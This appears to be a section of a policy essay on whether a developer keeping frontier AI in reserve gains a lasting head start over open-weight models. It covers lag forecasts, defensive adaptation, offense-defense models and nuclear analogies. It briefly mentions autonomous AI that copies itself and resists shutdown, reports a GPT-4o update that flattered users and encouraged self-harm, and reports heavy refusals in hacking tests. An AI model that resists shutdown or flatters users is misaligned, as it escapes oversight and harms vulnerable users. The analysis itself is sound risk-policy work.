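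Safety testing could take much longer than the technical work. If the hedger finished its model and then spent as long as OpenAI did between training GPT-4 and releasing it, activation would take more than seven months and the head start in the example would be slightly negative. OpenAI spent much of that time preparing a public product, which a hedger might not need. The hedger could also do most of the testing while holding the system in reserve. A trial activation in an isolated data centre would reveal many of the remaining delays, though it would bring back some of the risk the hedger wanted to avoid.

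### Published forecasts and their record

Doubleword's Jamie Dborin forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had also given a reason to doubt the forecast. When the analysis was repeated on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

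The flat average turned out more accurate than the falling line, although Raschka used a different index from either. Another warning came in June, when yaroslavvb found that the lag had already risen from its record low of 2.2 months to 3.4 months on the index Dborin had extrapolated.

Forecasts about Mythos Preview are easier to check because they concern a fixed capability. In April, the security expert Alex Stamos predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after 4.7 months, and open-weight models may have caught up in finding bugs even earlier. Stamos therefore probably overestimated slightly how long catching up would take.

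Interconnects was more sceptical that month. It expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind overall, and described a delay of 6 to 18 months between a capability appearing inside a closed lab and being reproduced in the open. Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview at exploits 6.1 months after Anthropic's staff got access to it on 24 February, and probably matched it at long attacks within 8.3 months. Both figures are near the bottom of the Interconnects range.

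In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Kimi K3, which came out ten weeks later, rivaled the best American models on several benchmarks but did much worse than they did in the British and American hacking tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented K3 as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink, but Amodei's estimate was more accurate than the article implied. Epoch AI still measured a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking in October.

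A more formal forecast, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* (2026), gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2026 open-weight models would match Mythos Preview on three tests covering science questions, software engineering and hacking. It fitted growth curves to the best scores on each test, then multiplied the three probabilities. The hacking forecast came true in August, when GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Mythos Preview's 83.1%. But GLM-5.3 was still behind on long attacks, so CyberGym is a weak test of whether two models are equally capable.

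The method has problems that bias its estimate in different directions. Multiplying the probabilities treats the tests as independent, but a model that passes one is more likely to pass the others, so the product is probably too low. *The Metric*, the site's explanation of its method, shows that each curve is based on only five or six models, too few to justify much confidence. It also reports that the lag on a software test fell from 440 days to 106, but that trend includes only the scores open-weight models have already matched.

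In July, scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's overall level. The trend for all Chinese developers gave 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot's steeper trend gave 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. The forecasts held Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161, so the intervals exclude uncertainty about it.

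These forecasts may have put the date too late. scaling01 put Claude Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview, and by Raschka's figures Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores Fable 5. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, three days before the forecast interval began. However, the comparison uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and scaling01 had argued that the firm's main index is a poor measure of general capability.

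On that main index, scaling01's trends showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but they showed no crossover on Epoch AI's index. Other forecasters also doubt that open-weight models will lead for long. FutureSearch (2026) gives a 35–45% chance that one briefly tops a major general leaderboard in 2027, but only a 13% chance that one leads for at least a quarter of the year.

Cloutier and colleagues found a trend that would be much worse for a hedger. They divide recent AI history into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next, reaching 4.8 months in the current era of AI agents. Another halving would cut the lag to 2.4 months and the head start in the worked example to 4.4 months. Three eras are weak evidence for that forecast, however, and even in the current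 era, open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2.

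## Whether a temporary head start gives lasting protection

A head start of a few months is useful only if it can be used to do something that still helps after rivals catch up. Repairing a flaw in a power company's software is one example, because the repair keeps working when attackers get a better model. An AI system that watches the company's network for intruders, however, may not be much use once the intruders have an equally good system.

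| Use of the head start | What remains when rivals catch up |
|---|---|
| Repairing software | The repair, until someone changes the code |
| Backup power for hospitals | The generators |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The screening, whichever model the customer used |
| Recording where advanced AI chips are | The record, if someone keeps it current |
| Detecting intruders with a better AI than theirs | Little |
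| Bargaining as the only owner of autonomous AI | Nothing |

The first four give lasting protection, and the last two give protection that fades with time. People who disagree about the value of a temporary head start mostly disagree about how much lasting protection anyone can build in a few months, and against which dangers.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that a government watching the frontier has to deal with only a few very large developers, while one trying to keep a fixed capability from criminals has to watch more people every year, because the access effect keeps lowering the cost of that capability. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with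 enough land a suspect.

Toner therefore wants governments to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities a little and use the delay to prepare. They could, for example, help infrastructure companies rework their security or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Toner also criticises advocates of open models who argue only that restrictions won't work, because that argument does nothing to reduce the danger.

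The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it, so a hedger's secrecy can shorten it. In the worked example, the private lead is two months and the lag is four, so defenders get six months if the hedger warns them and four if they learn of the capability from the first public model. But rivals would also learn from a public warning that the capability is achievable. A confidential warning would reduce this problem, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require leading developers to share such information with selected public bodies.

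Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, so they think there will be time to prepare defences. They add that a developer can miss a capability if it doesn't test rigorously. A developer that rarely runs the AI it holds in reserve may be especially likely to miss one.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what defenders can do once a capability has spread. Their example is a criminal who sends a company's employees convincing fraudulent emails written by AI. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train employees to spot the emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some misleading documents on its servers, so a thief who gets in learns less (remedy).

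Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, and measures the result. Society can start assessing before the dangerous model exists, but carrying out the response can be very slow. For example, governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

The speed of repair matters at least as much as the length of the head start. Suppose that the number of exposed systems in an industry halves every T months. After a head start of H months, the share still exposed is

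2^(−H/T)

| Time to halve the exposed systems (T) | Exposed after 6 months | Exposed after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 50% | 35% |
| 24 months | 84% | 77% |

These halving times are invented, but web browsers that update every week are probably near the top row and much industrial equipment near the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues write that infrastructure is slow to fix because some systems can't stop running for a fix, some depend on old software, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business. In the bottom row, three more months lower the exposed share from 84% to 77%. Repairing systems twice as fast would lower it from 84% to 71% without any extra time.

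Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, which may be the risk that leads a hedger to hold its system back.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes decisions, human approval, audits and ways to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. These measures could outlast a head start, but because they restrain the institutions that use AI, they would probably do much less against a system that runs on someone else's server and ignores the rules.

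### When more searching favours defenders

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that cybersecurity has survived a change like this before. Automated tools that search for software flaws have long worked at a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once take down major websites.

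Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, because an attacker can exploit any flaw the defender fails to find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a model in which either side can be right, depending on how much searching both do. A program has N flaws. Attackers search hard enough to find A of them and defenders hard enough to find D, each at random. The expected number that only the attackers know is

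A × (N − D)/N

for A and D up to N. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attackers' advantage first grows and then disappears:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Later, defenders have found nearly every flaw. Giving everyone a better search tool could therefore make things worse for a while, even if it eventually favours defence.

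A head start lets defenders do much of their searching for flaws first. If they find and repair 80 of 100 flaws before attackers get the model, attackers who later find 80 can use only 16 of them. If the defenders find 80 but repair only 40, the attackers can use 48. So the number of flaws Project Glasswing found is a poor measure of the protection it gave.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones. The first assumption may be too pessimistic. Attackers who download an AI model much like the one defenders used will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours defenders. The second assumption is too optimistic because software changes constantly. Defenders get a lasting advantage only if they find most of the flaws and keep finding them faster than programmers introduce new ones.

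Missile defence works differently. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their missiles, the ratio of defending to attacking missiles stays the same and the number of hits doubles. The defender never covers every path, because interceptors get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and pathogen attacks for later work, so we can't tell from their model which pattern those follow. Pilz and colleagues suspect that defenders could do badly in biology, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

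A temporary head start seems most valuable against attacks that depend on a limited number of fixable flaws. Much of cybersecurity fits that description reasonably well, but neglected industrial systems don't.

### Using the time to keep restraint possible

Barnett would use the time to preserve governments' ability to stop the training of more dangerous systems, which they may one day want to do. The proposed system of restraint would ban training runs above a compute threshold and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Of the 15 developments that Barnett lists as threats to this system, five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible.

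Developing a catastrophically dangerous model is one of the five, even if the developer never releases it. Barnett's definition covers models that could substantially help build a dangerous successor, so a finished autonomous system that can do AI research might well qualify. Other states could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy. By this reasoning, a developer that keeps finished weights in reserve makes later restraint harder, however carefully it uses them.

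A developer that stores only the training recipe and the chips avoids this problem but needs longer to activate its reserve, so the safest form of reserve is also the easiest for rivals to overtake.

Barnett doesn't expect a clear warning before restraint stops being possible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. The paper recommends acting early by building location tracking into new chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. The resulting institutions could outlast any developer's lead, but their rules would need constant revision. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after a year to block the same capability.

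Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on a single chokepoint, because one breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could undo the whole system. They also expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive, with licences for new models and limits on open weights and perhaps on hosted models. They cite the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which courts and later administrations rolled back. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

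Their case is strong for kinds of misuse that society has dealt with before, but weaker for an autonomous system that copies itself between servers and resists being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet as responses, and warns that even these might fail. Nobody has experience recovering from such an event, so we can infer little from the history of bug bounties and software updates.

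Governments can pursue more than one plan, since software companies can repair their products while officials track chips. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before deployment could give defenders useful time. The main conflict comes later, if the repairs are not enough and the only option left is to restrict what people may train or download.

### Renewing the reserve

A developer can try to maintain its head start by replacing its reserve model whenever the frontier advances. This can keep it ahead because algorithmic progress also improves the models it can train with its own compute (the performance effect), but it has to keep paying for new training runs.

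Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 up to $100 million in 2023, an increase of about 2.8-fold a year. If a hedger's costs grew at the same rate from $100 million, its next three yearly replacements would cost about $3.3 billion in total. The estimates are old, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's compute suggests that a better model doesn't always need a much larger run. But the estimates also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the chips that the hedger must keep available for activation.

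A developer that holds autonomous AI in reserve also gives up income. Pilz and colleagues note that the first developer to reach a useful capability may have a temporary monopoly on it. A developer that holds back can sell bounded tools but not the autonomous system, so it may have to compete for chips and staff against companies that sell everything they build.

Staying ahead doesn't give a developer back exclusive possession of older systems that others can already download. Whether its new system helps against the old ones depends on the type of contest. In financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better system can win most of the rewards, so even a small lead is valuable. But a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, even if someone else has a better one. Toner thinks using GPT-6-level defence to stop GPT-5-level attacks would work to some extent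 in some cases.

A better system can defend people only while somebody is running it, and a developer that holds its system in reserve has chosen not to run it. Pilz and colleagues point out that an advanced model that is hard to control would also be hard to use for defence. The developer could give a few defenders restricted access, as Anthropic did, but it would then accept some of the risk it wanted to avoid.

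A developer that keeps renewing its head start gives defenders time to prepare for each new capability, provided it warns them. But industries that take two years to repair half their systems would still be working on the first warning when the third or fourth arrived.

### The comparison with nuclear latency

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of the success of nuclear nonproliferation to enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to do without. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the frontier within months. Toner likewise writes that nuclear technology has not become steadily easier the way AI has.

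The history of the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium to separate out its useful form, weakens that contrast. An early enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) cites the physicist R. Scott Kemp, who wrote that by the 1960s a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

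*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Records at the National Security Archive show that in 1960 the staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission expected secrecy to limit the spread of only the latest centrifuge advances. Secrecy likewise helps a developer that holds autonomous AI in reserve at the frontier, but does little to protect its older capabilities.

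Stolen designs also helped centrifuges spread. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan used European designs to build his country's plant and later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. But a blueprint is much less useful than a set of weights. Iraq started a centrifuge programme in 1987 and recruited German engineers who knew an existing design, but it didn't test its machine until January 1991. By contrast, CAISI had run and tested GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release.

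Physical plants can also be destroyed, so a nuclear head start can grow again. Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, has both shortened and lengthened. American officials wanted the 2015 nuclear agreement to keep it at a year or more. By July 2024, after the agreement had broken down and Iran had installed better centrifuges, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities and destroyed or badly damaged most of its enrichment plants.

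The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but outsiders now find it harder to estimate. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran has declared but has not let inspectors visit. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A government could also bomb a data centre, but it couldn't destroy every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

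In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most countries with the technology to build nuclear weapons stopped short of doing so and seem content with the option. He credits their economic and security ties and a widespread norm against the bomb. Nuclear latency thus survived the spread of the technology, because a country that wants insurance against a future threat doesn't need to be the only one with the option.

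An AI hedger in the same position could also accept having no head start, as long as it can activate its AI quickly when needed and doesn't count on being first. The restraint Kemp describes may also be harder to maintain in AI, because companies earn money from deployment and anyone with a suitable server can run a released model.

### What could lengthen the head start

Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the head start by releasing their weights later. If all of them waited three extra months, the head start in the worked example would rise from six months to nine. If only the leading developer waited, and a competitor published an equally good model one month after the original date, the head start would grow by only one month. The full gain therefore requires either broad agreement among these developers or a leader with no close competitor.

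Delays also give a developer time to change its mind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recommends research on releasing models in stages, starting with partial access. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues also warn that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model. Removing dangerous material before training seems to work better for whole fields such as biology than for skills with both good and bad uses, and Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro removed only part of its hacking ability.

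Chip controls can't stop someone from running a downloaded model. Toner calls them useless against a person with eight graphics processors in a basement but more realistic against the enormous clusters that train frontier models. The controls could still lengthen the head start by slowing the companies that publish weights. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold, halving a company's training compute would delay it by about four months. Distilling a stronger model would recover some of that time.

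Limits on distillation could matter as much. In the earlier example, where distillation cuts a follower's compute needs to a third, blocking it completely would add about six months to the head start. Limits that only weakened distillation, so that it cut compute needs to half, would add a little over two months. Complete blocking is unlikely while leading companies sell access to their models.

Current American policy does little about open weights directly. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed frontier models, but it doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The framework wouldn't stop anyone from publishing weights, but it might lengthen the lag indirectly, because followers would have to wait longer to distil a closed model if a review delayed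 its release.

All these measures would also keep useful models from defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. In tests by the safety organisation SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. That makes GLM-5.2 more dangerous, but a security team that needs to reproduce an attack may have good reason to prefer it. Open weights also let independent researchers study models close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues say this happened with DeepSeek-R1.

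Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both points are reasons to give defenders access before the public release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Two weeks of early access might be enough for a security company to repair its own products, but a hospital would need much longer. Small security teams outside the programme would get access no earlier than attackers.
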